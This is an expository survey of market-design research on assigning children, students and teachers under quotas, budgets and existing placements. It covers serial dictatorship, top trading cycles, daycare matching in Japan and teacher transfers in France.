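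Fairness reduces efficiency only slightly in Yamagata, partly because all centres rank children in the same order. With ordinary capacities, serial dictatorship in that order would be both fair and efficient, so the entire loss arises because children need different amounts of staff time. In a city whose centres ranked children differently, fairness could also reduce efficiency through the conflict in Roth's three-student example. The estimates also depend on an assumption about staffing. Yamagata supplied the number of seats for each age but not the number of teachers, so Kamada and Kojima assumed the fewest teachers that would allow those seats.

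Some Japanese cities, including Yokohama and Sendai, already let centres with spare places for older children take more infants, but they do this case by case, without a mechanism of this kind.

### Siblings and children who already have a place

The simulations treated each child separately, but parents often care about the combination of places their children get, and some want to transfer a child who already attends a centre. *Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments* (Aziz, Csáji and colleagues, 2026) includes both in one model. Each family ranks the possible joint assignments of its children, and no family may receive one it likes less than its existing assignment. The centres have only ordinary capacity limits.

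The definition of an available seat also changes when a family has more than one child to place. Suppose the older child attends a centre with one seat, and the parents want to move this child to another centre and give the seat to the younger one. If the first centre compares the two children, it keeps the older one, who has priority, even though the family could make both moves without affecting anyone else. Aziz and his co-authors therefore remove all of a family's current places before checking whether it could get something better. A matching is then wasteful if a family can improve without displacing another family's child, and unfair if it can improve by displacing one with lower priority.

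When families have joint preferences over their children's places, these two goals can be incompatible even without a distributional quota. Deciding whether any matching satisfies both is NP-complete, even if no family has more than three children. The natural extension of the cutoff procedure also no longer guarantees full fairness, because one child's move can depend on a sibling's place at another centre.

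One of the two compromises that Aziz and colleagues offer starts from a fair matching and lets families improve their assignments as long as no improvement creates justified envy. Some seats may stay empty, but only where filling them would be unfair. Ehlers and colleagues accepted similar waste under hard floors and ceilings.

The other compromise allows no waste but weakens fairness. A family can object to an assignment only if a master list ranks it above the families it would displace and those families could return to the places they held at the start. A matching with no waste and no such objections always exists, and a city can reach one by repeatedly granting valid requests. Each request is easy to check, but finding the final matching is PLS-hard, so no known method is fast for every large market.

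## When serial dictatorship is efficient under constraints, 2013 to 2025

Serial dictatorship (SD) is efficient and strategy-proof under every hereditary constraint, but it can be inefficient under others. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to attend the only school in a market, which must take both or neither, perhaps because a class needs two students. Whoever chooses first cannot enter, because the school may not take one student alone, and the other then cannot enter for the same reason. SD places nobody, although placing both would give each of them what they want.

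### Accessible constraints

A constraint is accessible if every nonempty permitted group has at least one member who can leave so that the remaining group is still permitted. A school can then build any permitted group one student at a time. The rule for Ana and Ben is not accessible, because if either leaves, the other cannot stay.

SD needs a slightly stronger condition because it uses a fixed order. A constraint is accessible in a given order if the member of a permitted group who comes last in that order can always leave and the remaining group is still permitted. Suppose a school must have at least half as many minority students as majority students. Two minority and four majority students satisfy this rule, but one minority and four majority students do not, so the constraint is not hereditary. It is accessible in any order that puts minority students first, because a majority student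 can always leave, and so can any student if the school has only minority students. If majority students come first, one of them might be kept out even though a minority student who enters later makes room for her.

School districts in China have a similar constraint, because the government limits the share of each school's students who come from outside the district. That constraint is accessible if local students come first.

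In 2025, Imamura and Kawase proved that SD is efficient, individually rational and group strategy-proof whenever the constraint is accessible in the order that SD uses. To see why it is efficient, suppose that some feasible matching dominates the SD outcome. The first student in the order whose place differs between the two prefers her place in the dominating matching. If we remove the students after her from that matching, starting with the last, accessibility keeps it feasible at each step. This leaves the earlier students in their SD places and her in the place she prefers, so she could have taken that place when her turn came. But SD gives each student her favourite among the places open to her, so no dominating matching can exist.

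The incentive result does not depend on the constraint. If a coalition misreports, the first student in the order whose place changes has the same options as before, because the students ahead of her have the same places. She must belong to the coalition, since otherwise she would make the same choice, and she now has something worse than her favourite option. Therefore no coalition can help one member without hurting another.

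Under a hereditary constraint, a permitted group stays permitted if any student leaves it, so serial dictatorship is efficient whatever order the students choose in. The order still affects who benefits and how many people get a place, as it would for the three families in Los Angeles.

### When the order depends on earlier choices

Some accessible constraints are not accessible in any single order. In one of Imamura and Kawase's examples, a school can take student 1 alone, student 3 alone, either of them together with student 2, or all three. Another school has one ordinary seat. If student 1 attends the first school, student 2 has to choose before student 3, because the school cannot take students 1 and 3 without student 2. If student 1 goes elsewhere, student 3 has to choose before student 2, because the first school cannot take student 2 alone.

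The solution is to let student 1 choose first and then set the order of the other two according to her choice. This is still group strategy-proof, because a student's own report cannot affect when she chooses.

Imamura and Kawase extend this idea to any market in which one school has an accessible constraint and the others have only capacities. Their procedure starts with a list of all students. At each step, the first remaining student on the list who could join the school with the accessible constraint chooses. If nobody could join it, the first remaining student chooses.

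Their theorem that this procedure is always efficient is too broad as stated. Suppose the special school can take student 1 alone, student 2 alone, students 2 and 3 together, or all three. This constraint is accessible. Suppose also that all three want to attend and student 1 heads the list. She takes a place, and students 2 and 3 can then join her only together. The procedure leaves both out, although the school could take everyone. The proof works if a permitted group can always grow, one student at a time, into any larger permitted group that contains it. Their example has this property.

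### Constraints that defeat every mechanism

With two accessible schools, there may be no good mechanism. Suppose East can take Ben alone or both Ana and Ben, and West can take Ana alone or both. Ana prefers East and Ben prefers West, but both would accept either school. Each can attend their favourite school only if the other goes there too.

Only two matchings are efficient, one with both students at East and one with both at West. If a mechanism places both at West, Ana can report that West is unacceptable. The only efficient and individually rational matching then places both at East, so she gains by lying. If the mechanism places both at East, Ben can gain in the same way. Each school's constraint is accessible in some order, but East's requires Ben to choose first and West's requires Ana to.

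Rules that require equal numbers cause a similar problem even if every other school has an ordinary capacity. Suppose Park must enrol as many girls as boys, and Hill has one seat. Ana is the only girl and Ben the only boy. Imamura and Kawase show that no mechanism is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof in this market. A shortened version of their argument is based on what such a mechanism would have to do in six cases.

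| Case | Ana's acceptable schools, best first | Ben's acceptable schools, best first | Required matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hill | Park | Ana at Hill |
| 2 | Hill, Park | Park | Ana at Hill |
| 3 | Hill, Park | Park, Hill | Ana at Hill |
| 4 | Hill | Park, Hill | Ana at Hill |
| 5 | Park, Hill | Hill, Park | Ben at Hill |
| 6 | Hill | Hill, Park | Ben at Hill |

In case 1, Ben cannot attend Park alone, so efficiency requires that Ana get Hill. She must also get Hill in case 2, or she would gain by leaving Park off her list. Ben gets nothing in case 2, so adding Hill to his list in case 3 must not get him into Park, which rules out Park for Ana too. Giving Hill to Ben would be inefficient, because both students would rather attend Park together, so Ana gets Hill. She must get Hill again in case 4, because otherwise she could get it by adding Park to her list.

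Case 5 is case 3 with the roles reversed. Ana gets no place in case 5, so she must not be able to get Hill by listing only Hill, and Hill therefore goes to Ben in case 6. Ana's list is the same in cases 4 and 6, so if Ben's true preferences are those in case 4, he gets nothing by telling the truth but gets Hill by listing it first, as in case 6.

Imamura and Kawase's necessity theorem generalises this example. For any school whose constraint is not accessible, they construct a market in which every other school has one seat and no mechanism is at once efficient, individually rational and group strategy-proof. The theorem covers programmes that close if they have too few students, and rules that keep the mix of students near a fixed proportion. In 2003, for example, Cambridge, Massachusetts, required each school's share of poorer students to be close to the district's overall share. The theorem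 does not imply that a mechanism would fail in every district with such a rule. It requires at least two schools. With a single school that must take both Ana and Ben or neither, the authority can admit both if both want to come.

### Serial dictatorship that looks ahead

Another approach is to check, before offering a student a place, whether later students can make that place possible. *Matching with Quorums* (Monte and Tumennasan, 2012) developed such a mechanism for firms that assign workers to projects and universities that cancel courses with too few students.

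Their example has three workers and five projects. Projects A, B and C need at least two workers each, while D and E take one each.

| Worker | Preferences, best first | Place under ordinary SD | Place under SD that looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, E, B, C | D | A |
| 2 | B, D, E, A, C | E | D |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B | None | A |

In their version of ordinary SD, a worker who chooses a project that fails to open gets nothing. Worker 1 foresees that nobody would join her at A, so she takes D. Worker 2 takes E for the same reason, and worker 3 is left without a project. This is inefficient because workers 1 and 3 would both be better off together at A, with worker 2 still at E. SD is also not strategy-proof here, because the first two workers do not choose their favourite projects.

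The new mechanism makes sure that projects already chosen will open. Worker 1 can take A because A needs only one more worker and two are left. Worker 2 cannot take B, because A and B would each need another worker and only one is left. She takes D instead, and worker 3 has to join A.

Kamiyama (2013), in *A note on the serial dictatorship with project closures*, extended the idea to general constraints. As Imamura and Kawase describe it, each student in turn gets her favorite school among those that still allow a feasible assignment of everyone after her. The mechanism is efficient and group strategy-proof for the same reasons as serial dictatorship under ordinary capacities.

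These results assume that every student prefers any school to having no place. Otherwise, worker 3 might refuse to join A, which would then close. The mechanism could check in advance which schools later students accept, but those students could then manipulate it. Suppose Ana chooses first in the market with East and West. She can have East only if Ben accepts it, so he can keep her out by reporting that East is unacceptable. Both then go to West, his first choice.

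Under completely general constraints, an authority can therefore always have any two of efficiency, individual rationality and group strategy-proofness, but not always all three. It can give up group strategy-proofness by checking what later students will accept, or individual rationality by forcing them to attend. It can also give up efficiency by leaving everyone without a place, but this is not a practical option.

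### Which other mechanisms exist

Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, do not require individual rationality, so nobody has a right to refuse an assignment. Their model allows any constraint on who may get what at the same time. Under every such constraint, sequential dictatorship is efficient and group strategy-proof. Sequential dictatorship is look-ahead SD, except that earlier choices can determine who chooses next. It works even with the equal-numbers rule at Park, because if Ana chooses Park, Ben has to go there too.

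Root and Ahn then ask which other mechanisms have both properties. With two people, the answer is a family of mechanisms that give both people their first choices if these are compatible. If not, one person, whom Root and Ahn call the local dictator, gets her first choice, and the other gets his best option compatible with it. Different conflicts can have different local dictators, but two conflicts that involve the same first choice by the same person must have the same one.

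To see what this rule requires, suppose that two doctors must take different posts and that, under a rural quota, at least one must work in a rural area. Posts a and b are in the city, and c and d are rural. The numbers in the table mark the incompatible pairs of first choices. Pairs with the same number must have the same local dictator.

| Doctor 1's first choice | Doctor 2 wants a | Doctor 2 wants b | Doctor 2 wants c | Doctor 2 wants d |
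|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | Compatible | Compatible |
| b | 1 | 1 | Compatible | Compatible |
| c | Compatible | Compatible | 2 | Compatible |
| d | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible | 3 |

To see why, suppose that doctor 1 wins when both want a, but doctor 2 wins when doctor 1 wants a and doctor 2 wants b. If both like a best and doctor 2 likes b second, an honest list would send her to a rural post, but she can get b by listing it first. One doctor must therefore win every conflict over city posts. The authority can still decide separately who wins a conflict over c and who wins one over d, so there are 2³ = 8 possible mechanisms. Without the rural quota, it could choose the winner separately for each of the four posts, and there would be 2⁴ = 16.

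At the other extreme, everyone must get the same thing, as when a group elects one candidate. With three or more candidates, the rule connects all the conflicts, and one person must win them all. This is the two-person case of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result on why voting rules are open to manipulation.

With more than two people, Root and Ahn show that a mechanism is efficient and group strategy-proof exactly when it follows the two-person rule for every pair, whatever the others report. This condition helps to check a proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show how to construct every mechanism that satisfies it. In some settings, such as pairing students as roommates, only sequential dictatorships satisfy the condition. Ordinary school choice usually allows other mechanisms, such as top trading cycles.

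### Efficient matchings that serial dictatorship cannot reach

When capacities are the only constraint, SD can produce any efficient matching, given the right order. *Efficient Matching under General Constraints* (Imamura and Kawase 2022, published 2024) identifies exactly which constraints preserve this property. In a budget version of its example, school A has 2 to spend. Student 2 costs 2, perhaps because of a disability, and students 1 and 3 cost 1 each. School B has one seat and no budget limit. Students 1 and 3 prefer B to A, and student 2 prefers A to B.

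Placing students 1 and 3 at A and student 2 at B is efficient. Student 1 or student 3 could move to B only if student 2 moved to A, but A cannot take student 2 together with whichever of them stayed. Yet no order of students makes SD produce this matching, because SD always gives the first student her first choice and here nobody has hers.

In this market, SD is efficient whatever order the students choose in, but it always leaves one of them without a place. If student 1 chooses first, she takes B, and A can then afford only one of the other two. If student 2 chooses first, she uses up A's budget, and only one of students 1 and 3 can be placed, at B. The one efficient matching that SD never produces is also the only efficient matching that places all three students.

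The problem is that A's constraint is not a matroid. A matroid is a hereditary constraint in which, whenever one permitted group is smaller than another, some member of the larger group can join the smaller one. Suppose a school has two seats and can take at most one majority student. If one permitted group is a single majority student and another is a different majority student with a minority student, the minority student can join the first group. But school A can take student 2 alone or students 1 and 3 together, and neither 1 nor 3 can join 2. In a matroid, all permitted groups that no one else can join are the same size.

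Ordinary capacities, type ceilings and separate regional caps are matroids, but budgets usually are not. Under any matroid constraint, SD can reach every efficient matching. But if even one school's constraint is not a matroid, the set of SD outcomes differs from the set of efficient matchings for some preferences and some capacities at the other schools.

To prove the first part, Imamura and Kawase start from an efficient matching and use a version of top trading cycles to look for trades. Every student points to her favourite school among those that could take her if someone left. The procedure then finds the shortest chain of moves and carries it out. Because the original matching is efficient, no trade can improve it, and every student keeps her place. The order in which students leave the procedure is then an SD order that produces the matching.

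Some of these trades work only if more than one pair of children swaps at once. Suppose one school takes at most one girl and one boy, and another takes at most one local child and one from outside. The first has a local girl and a boy from outside, and the second has a girl from outside and a local boy. All four want to change schools. If only the girls swap, the second school has two local children. If only the local girl and the local boy swap, the first school has two boys. The other two swaps also break a quota, but all four children can move at once.

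SD that looks ahead can also miss efficient matchings. Monte and Tumennasan give an example in which every project needs all the workers. With three workers and four projects, one project is every worker's third choice, and each of the others is some worker's last choice. Assigning everyone to the shared third choice is efficient, because any other project would make someone worse off. SD never produces this matching, because the first worker to choose would pick their favorite project instead.

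### Testing whether a matching is efficient

When the constraints form a matroid, serial dictatorship gives a city a quick way to test whether its existing assignment can be improved without hurting anyone. The city finds a student who already has the best place open to her, fixes her place, and repeats with the remaining students. If it can fix every student's place this way, the assignment is efficient. If it reaches a point where none of the remaining students has the best place open to her, some trade would improve the assignment.

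For schools A and B, this test would wrongly reject the efficient matching because nobody has her first choice. Imamura and Kawase therefore devised a test that works under any constraint. It considers only the feasible matchings that every student likes at least as well as the original one. Students then choose one at a time, in any order. Each takes the best school she gets in any of these matchings that is consistent with the earlier choices. If every student ends up at her original school, the original matching was efficient. Otherwise, the test produces an efficient matching that dominates it.

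In the example, student 1 would like B, but no matching gives it to her without harming someone else, so she stays at A. The other two students stay in place for the same reason. The test correctly classifies the matching as efficient.

With budget constraints, however, checking whether a matching is efficient is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large market. Suppose a student takes up her school's whole budget of 100 and wants to move to another school whose budget is also fully spent, and every student there wants to move to her school. To make room for her, a group costing at least 100 must leave, but her old school can afford a group costing at most 100. An improvement therefore exists only if some group costs exactly 100, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem. Imamura and Kawase expect standard optimisation software to handle most practical cases quickly.

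Used as a mechanism, this procedure is not strategy-proof in general. Students' reports determine which matchings it considers, so a student can affect the choices of those who come before her.

### How many students get a place

Efficient matchings can differ greatly in size. Ashlagi and colleagues give the example of a school with 20 seats and three types of students. It can take at most 10 students of types 1 and 2 combined, and at most 10 of types 1 and 3 combined. Admitting 10 students of type 1 is efficient, but so is admitting 10 of type 2 and 10 of type 3. If the students of type 1 choose first, serial dictatorship can leave half the seats empty.

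Their mechanism, SD with dynamic menus, is designed to place as many students as possible. Before anyone chooses, it calculates the largest number of students it could place under the quotas if the authority could split students between schools. Then, for each student in turn, it checks whether she can have her favourite school without reducing the total below that number. If not, it checks her next choice.

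Sometimes the calculation leaves room for only part of a student. The mechanism then gives her the whole place and adjusts the quotas. It raises the upper limit for her type at that school, lowers it at one or more others, and moves any minimum by the same amount. These adjustments never add up to more than one student for any type at any school. A quota that covers three types can therefore be off by at most three students, and no quota is off by more than the total number of types. The mechanism meets the quotas exactly if they are nested at each school, meaning that for any two quotas, either they share no types or one covers all the types in the other.

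Ashlagi and his co-authors illustrate the adjustment with two schools and three students, each of a different type. Each school must enrol one or two students from every pair of types. No actual matching can do this, because one school gets at most one student and so has nobody from the other two types. The calculation can satisfy the quotas only by sending half of each student to each school. The mechanism gives all three students their first choices and misses only one quota, by one student.

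The mechanism is strategy-proof if every student accepts every school, or if the authority already knows which schools each student accepts. Its outcome is efficient only among matchings that respect the adjusted quotas. Being off by three students hardly matters for a large school but might be unacceptable for a daycare centre with legal staffing limits.

Placing as many students as possible can also disadvantage particular groups. In the school with 20 seats, each student of type 1 counts toward both limits. If enough students of the other two types apply, admitting one student of type 1 reduces the total to 19. The mechanism would therefore reject every student of type 1, even those who choose first. Ordinary SD would admit them, and both outcomes are efficient.

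### School priorities

Like ordinary SD, these variants ignore school priorities, so they generally create justified envy. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (Hamdan, 2026) shows how an authority can reduce this envy by choosing the order in which students pick, but some quotas limit this choice. Under the Chinese limit on outsiders, SD is guaranteed to be efficient only if all local students pick before all outsiders, even where a school gives some outsiders higher priority.

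## Reassignment from existing placements, 2018 to 2025

Under serial dictatorship (SD), every place is free when the first person chooses. Many authorities instead reassign people who already hold places, such as teachers who ask for a transfer or students who want to leave their local school. Individual rationality then means that each person has the right to stay, which SD can violate. If Ana and Ben each hold a post and Ben chooses first, he can take Ana's post even if she likes it best. A modified SD could rule out choices that violate a later person's right to stay, but later people could then manipulate the outcome by misreporting their preferences.

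The right to stay also limits fairness. Suppose Ana holds the only post at North and wants to keep it, while Ben likes North best and has higher priority there. Every individually rational matching leaves Ana at North, so Ben has justified envy.

### A school with a limited budget

Imamura and Kawase give an example in which no mechanism is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. They simplified it from work by Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym on refugee resettlement. In the version here, school C has a scholarship budget of 2, and schools A and B have one seat each, with B's empty.

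| Student | Cost to C | Current school | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C | A, B, C |
| 2 | 1 | C | A, B, C |
| 3 | 2 | A | C, A |

Student 3 can move to C only if students 1 and 2 both leave. They are willing to, since one can take the seat student 3 gives up at A and the other can take the empty seat at B. Only two matchings are efficient and individually rational. Both place student 3 at C, and they differ only in whether student 1 or student 2 gets A.

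Suppose the mechanism sends student 1 to B. She can falsely report that she prefers staying at C to moving to B. The mechanism then has to give her A or leave her at C. If she stays, student 3 cannot move, and all three students would do at least as well with student 1 at A, student 2 at B and student 3 at C. Efficiency therefore requires the mechanism to give her A, so she gains by lying. If the mechanism sends student 2 to B instead, student 2 can gain in the same way.

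The lie works because student 1 has a right to stay. If nobody held a place at the start, SD would be efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof in this market, because a budget is a hereditary constraint.

A weaker requirement is that a mechanism produce some Pareto improvement whenever the existing matching is inefficient. A strategy-proof mechanism can meet this requirement in the three-student example. But Delacrétaz and his co-authors showed that no strategy-proof mechanism can meet it in some markets where places have limits on several resources and families need different amounts of each.

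Limits on head counts can cause the same problem as budgets. In an example by Suzuki and colleagues, two students attend school c1, which has two seats, and both prefer c3 to c2 and c2 to c1. Schools c2 and c3 have one seat each. The district can run two schools at once only if they are close together, which rules out running c1 with c3. Every efficient matching places one student at c3 and the other at c2. The student placed at c2 can falsely report that she prefers c1 to c2. The mechanism must then give her c3, because the other student cannot attend c3 while she stays at c1. If the district could run c1 and c3 together, the mechanism could leave her at c1 and give the other student c3, so her false report would not get her c3.

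### Top trading cycles under quotas

Top trading cycles suits reassignment because people trade places they already hold. The difficulty under quotas is filling empty seats, because whether a student can take one may depend on the student's current placement.

Suzuki and colleagues solved this problem for constraints whose permitted enrolment vectors form an M-convex set. This is an M-natural-convex set in which every vector has the same total, as when every student must have a place. Such constraints include minimum and maximum quotas for schools, for separate regions and for student types. The result also requires the existing matching to satisfy the quotas.

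The district first puts all students in one common list. The mechanism then works in rounds:

1. If any remaining students currently hold places at a school, the school points to the first of them on the list. Otherwise, it points to the first remaining student who could move there alone without breaking a quota. A school that no remaining student could join leaves the procedure.
2. Each student points to her favourite school among those that remain.
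3. Every student in a cycle moves to the school she points to, or stays if she already attends it, and leaves the procedure.
4. The other students keep their current places for now, and the next round begins.

One example has three teachers and three schools. Elm and Oak are in the city and may have at most two teachers between them. Moor is in the countryside. Elm has two posts, and Oak and Moor have one each.

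| Teacher | Current school | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Moor | Oak, Elm, Moor |
| Ben | Elm | Moor, Elm, Oak |
| Cleo | Elm | Oak, Elm, Moor |

Oak is empty, but Ana cannot move there alone because the city has reached its cap. Ben cannot move to Moor alone because it is full.

Moor points to Ana and Elm points to Ben if the list is Ana, Ben, Cleo. Oak cannot point to Ana, so it points to Ben, who could move there from Elm without changing the city's total. Ana and Cleo point to Oak, and Ben points to Moor. This creates a cycle in which Ana moves to Oak and Ben moves to Moor. The numbers at Elm, Oak and Moor change from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1), so the city still has two teachers. Ana uses the place under the city's cap that Ben gave up, but at a different school. Oak and Moor are full in the next round, so Cleo stays at Elm.

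Cleo also wanted Oak and could have moved there alone. If Oak ranks her above Ana, Cleo has justified envy. The mechanism ignores the schools' own rankings and uses only the common list, whose order can affect who moves. If Cleo came before Ben on the list, Oak would point to her and she would take the post. Ana and Ben would then trade places in the second round. This outcome is also efficient, and it would leave all three teachers better off than at the start.

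The common list also prevents moves that are feasible separately but not together. Suppose a region has room for one more student, and two empty schools there could each take either of two students from outside. Both schools point to whichever student comes first on the list, so only one student can enter the region in that round. Suzuki and colleagues proved that the list prevents such combinations under every M-convex set. Carrying out the shortest cycles first would also respect the quotas, but Imamura and Kawase point out that this rule is not strategy-proof.

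The mechanism is individually rational because a student's current school stays in the procedure as long as she does. It is efficient and strategy-proof for much the same reasons as ordinary top trading cycles. Suzuki and colleagues also had to show that a school keeps pointing to the same student until she leaves, and that later trades never reopen a school that has left the procedure. If no student starts with a place, the mechanism becomes SD in the order of the list.

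The requirement that the existing matching satisfy the quotas is easy to meet in a school district where children attend their local school by default. But when an authority introduces a quota to correct a distribution that is too unequal, the existing matching violates it. If everyone likes their current place best, that matching is also the only individually rational one.

### Generalized matroids

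In 2025, Imamura and Kawase extended this mechanism to constraints that depend on who the students are, and to markets where some students start without a place. They also found the limits of such extensions.

Their condition is that the constraint be a generalized matroid. For a single school, this means that for any two permitted groups, X and Y, any student who is in X but not in Y can move to Y, either alone or in exchange for one student who is in Y but not in X, with both groups still permitted afterward.

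School C in the budget example fails this test. It can take students 1 and 2 together, or student 3 alone. Moving student 1 from the first group to the second would put students 1 and 3 together, and exchanging student 1 for student 3 would put students 2 and 3 together. Either pair costs 3, which is over the school's budget.

Unlike a matroid, a generalized matroid can include minimum quotas. A school can have floors and ceilings for any collection of groups, provided that any two groups either share no students or one contains the other. For example, it could limit its total enrolment, the number of students from poor families, and the number of those poorer students who live nearby. Limits on groups that overlap in other ways may not form a generalized matroid. Suppose a school may take at most one girl and at most one local child. It can take a girl from outside the area with a local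 boy, or a local girl alone. Adding the outside girl to the local girl would make two girls, and swapping the two girls would put the local girl with the local boy, making two local children.

A generalized matroid that allows the school to be empty is an ordinary matroid. The condition therefore excludes a programme that must have either no students or at least two.

Imamura and Kawase proved that it is sufficient for the constraint on the whole matching to be a generalized matroid. Their version of top trading cycles is then efficient, individually rational and group strategy-proof. It treats each student-school pair as a separate school and then runs a mechanism like that of Suzuki and colleagues. The constraint on the whole matching is a generalized matroid if each school's own constraint is one and no other limit links the schools.

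They also proved that the condition is, in one sense, necessary. If a market has at least three schools and one school's constraint is not a generalized matroid, then every other school can be given one seat, and the students' existing places chosen, so that no mechanism is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof.

A district with such a school may still avoid the conflict, because the proof chooses the existing places to create it, and people in the district may start elsewhere. In the budget example, the conflict disappears if nobody holds a place. But the theorem implies that a district cannot rely on the school's rule alone for a guarantee. It would also have to check the other schools' capacities and the existing places, and the existing places change every year.

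The necessity result also applies only to each school's own constraint, not to limits that link schools. The example with c1, c2 and c3 shows that a linking limit that is not M-convex can make a good mechanism impossible, but not that it always does.

### Teacher transfers in France

France's education ministry employs about 400,000 public school teachers and assigns them centrally. A teacher who wants to move to another part of the country is first matched to one of 31 regions and then to a school within it. Of the 17,000 tenured teachers who asked for a new assignment in 2013, 40.9 percent got one. In a 2018 draft of *The Design of Teacher Assignment*, Combe, Tercieux and Terrier traced part of this low mobility to the assignment mechanism.

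France reassigns teachers using a modified version of deferred acceptance (DA), which moves each teacher to the top of her current school's ranking and then runs DA. The mechanism is strategy-proof and guarantees that no teacher loses her post against her will. But it can prevent exchanges that the teachers want and that would also improve the schools' assignments under their original rankings.

In a variant of Roth's three-student example, teachers 1, 2 and 3 hold the only posts at schools a, b and c. Teacher 1 ranks the schools b, a, c, and the other two rank them a, b, c. School a ranks the teachers 3, 2, 1, and b ranks them 1, 2, 3. Moving each school's current teacher to the top of its ranking changes a's ranking to 1, 3, 2 and b's to 2, 1, 3, the priorities in Roth's example. As before, teacher 3's application to a sets off a chain of rejections, and all three teachers end up where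 they started.

If teachers 1 and 2 swapped, both would get their first choice, and each school would get a teacher it originally ranked higher. Under the original rankings, all three teachers have justified envy if nobody moves, but only teacher 3 has it after the swap. DA without existing places never produces a matching that can be improved in this way.

Combe and colleagues therefore proposed the block exchange algorithm. It starts from the existing assignment and lets teachers trade posts if each one prefers her new school and that school ranks her above the teacher she replaces. The outcome can depend on which trades come first, and some rules for choosing trades make the mechanism strategy-proof.

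The resulting matching is efficient for both teachers and schools. In France the schools' rankings come from a government points system that rewards experience and gives priority to teachers who have a disability, work in a disadvantaged school or want to rejoin a spouse. Counting the rankings as preferences is a way to protect these policy goals. If only the teachers' preferences counted, experienced teachers could trade their way out of disadvantaged schools and leave novices in their place.

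The mechanism can still override an individual teacher's priority. Teacher 3 has the highest priority at a, but teacher 2 gets the post there because teacher 3 can offer only the post at c, which neither of the other teachers wants.

The 2018 draft compared the mechanisms in 49 subjects, using simulations based on the lists teachers had submitted. In 30 of these subjects, which accounted for 95.9 percent of the teachers, the French mechanism could be improved for teachers, for schools and in fairness at the same time. The new mechanisms more than doubled the number of teachers who moved and increased the number without justified envy by 49 percent. They also lowered the share of inexperienced teachers in disadvantaged regions. In the published article, Combe, Tercieux and Terrier (2022) estimated teachers' preferences instead of assuming that the submitted lists reflected them, and the number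 who moved more than tripled.

The same economists gave a lower estimate in a policy proposal, *Améliorer la mobilité des enseignants sans pénaliser les académies les moins attractives* (Terrier, Combe and Tercieux, 2019). They estimated that a new procedure could increase transfers by more than 30 percent while taking account of the needs of the least attractive regions. The English version, IPP's *How can we improve teachers mobility*, adds that more mobility without safeguards could concentrate young teachers even further in disadvantaged districts. These estimates use different assumptions about preferences and different safeguards, so they are better evidence that the French mechanism blocks useful transfers than of how many it blocks.

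These safeguards can also be written as minimum quotas. Suppose a school has one veteran, one mid-career teacher and one novice. To keep its staff at least as experienced as before, it needs at least one veteran, at least two teachers who are veterans or mid-career, and three teachers in total. These groups are nested, so the quotas form a generalized matroid. Imamura and Kawase use this to derive from their theorem that a strategy-proof mechanism for teacher transfers exists, and to strengthen that result to group strategy-proofness. A school could also add a ceiling, such as at most one more veteran than it has now, to stop popular schools from accumulating veterans.

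Combe, Dur and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design for Distributional Objectives in (Re)assignment*, developed a mechanism for this purpose. Using French data, they found that it narrowed the gap in teacher experience between regions more than the current mechanism did and gave teachers higher average welfare. Quotas like these protect a school's mix of teachers but do not guarantee that the more experienced of two applicants gets a particular post.

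### Interdistrict choice and distributional objectives

A district that wants to correct an existing imbalance needs a rule that its current placements satisfy. In 2023, Isa Hafalir, Fuhito Kojima and Bumin Yenmez proposed one that scores each matching by how well it serves a distributional objective and permits every matching that scores at least as well as the existing one.

For example, suppose three schools have 4, 1 and 1 students and the ideal is two at each. The differences from the ideal add up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the rule forbids a sum larger than the existing one, the schools can move to 3, 2 and 1 students, where the sum is 2, but not to 5, 1 and 0, where it is 6. The existing matching always satisfies the rule, so nobody has to give up her place to meet it. But if students at the first school do not want to move to the other two, the imbalance remains.

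Hafalir, Kojima and Yenmez showed that if the objective satisfies a discrete form of concavity, a version of top trading cycles is individually rational, strategy-proof and efficient among the matchings this rule permits. Imamura and Kawase note that under this condition the permitted matchings form a generalized matroid. The mechanism again puts trades ahead of school priorities, so it can create justified envy.

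In 2022, the same three economists studied how to assign students across district borders while keeping the matching stable. Districts often resist such transfers because school funding depends on enrolment. One remedy is to require each district to receive as many students from outside as it sends away. But *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (Kamada, Kojima and Matsushita, 2025) describes the 2022 study's conditions for a suitable stable mechanism as quite restrictive. By the early 2020s, 43 American states had some form of interdistrict choice, but where participation is voluntary, many districts refuse students from outside or admit only strong ones.

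The Chinese province of Hebei abolished high school admissions between cities in 2024 because some cities were losing their best students. Kamada and colleagues suggest that a balance rule would address this concern too, but the rule balances only the number of students, so a city could still lose its strongest students and receive weaker ones in return.

### Daycare transfers between municipalities

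Japanese municipalities pay much of the cost of daycare and usually admit only their own residents. Tokyo's 23 wards each run a separate match, although many families live near a border or commute across one. Kamada and colleagues estimated what these families could gain if the wards exchanged children under a balance rule. An exchange can involve more than two wards, as when one ward sends two children to a second, the second sends two to a third, and the third sends two to the first.

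Their procedure starts from the places children would get if each ward ran its own match. It then moves children in cycles that respect priorities, much like stable improvement cycles. For each child who takes a seat in a ward, another child in the cycle must either give up a seat there or be a resident of that ward who had no place. The number of children entering each ward therefore stays equal to the number leaving.

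Unlike top trading cycles, this procedure never overrides a priority. Every daycare ranks residents above outsiders, so the separate matches are fair to begin with, and each cycle preserves fairness. No other fair matching that satisfies the balance rule Pareto dominates the final one. A third child's priority can still prevent two families from swapping places across a border.

The simulations covered about 60,000 children in Tokyo and 1,295 in Koriyama, a city in northeastern Japan. Koriyama already runs a single match, so Kamada and colleagues divided it along the borders of three former municipalities to see how much worse the results would be with separate matches. They tried two balance rules, one for each age group separately and one for the total only.

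| Outcome | Separate matches | Balance within each age group | Balance in total | Full integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo: children with a place | 53.7% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| Tokyo: children better off than with separate matches | | 11.5% | 12.1% | 26.3% |
| Tokyo: share of the welfare gain from full integration | | 39.2% | 41.5% | 100% |
| Koriyama: children with a place | 68.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 75.9% |
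| Koriyama: children better off than with separate matches | | 8.7% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Koriyama: share of the welfare gain from full integration | | 52.2% | 59.6% | 100% |

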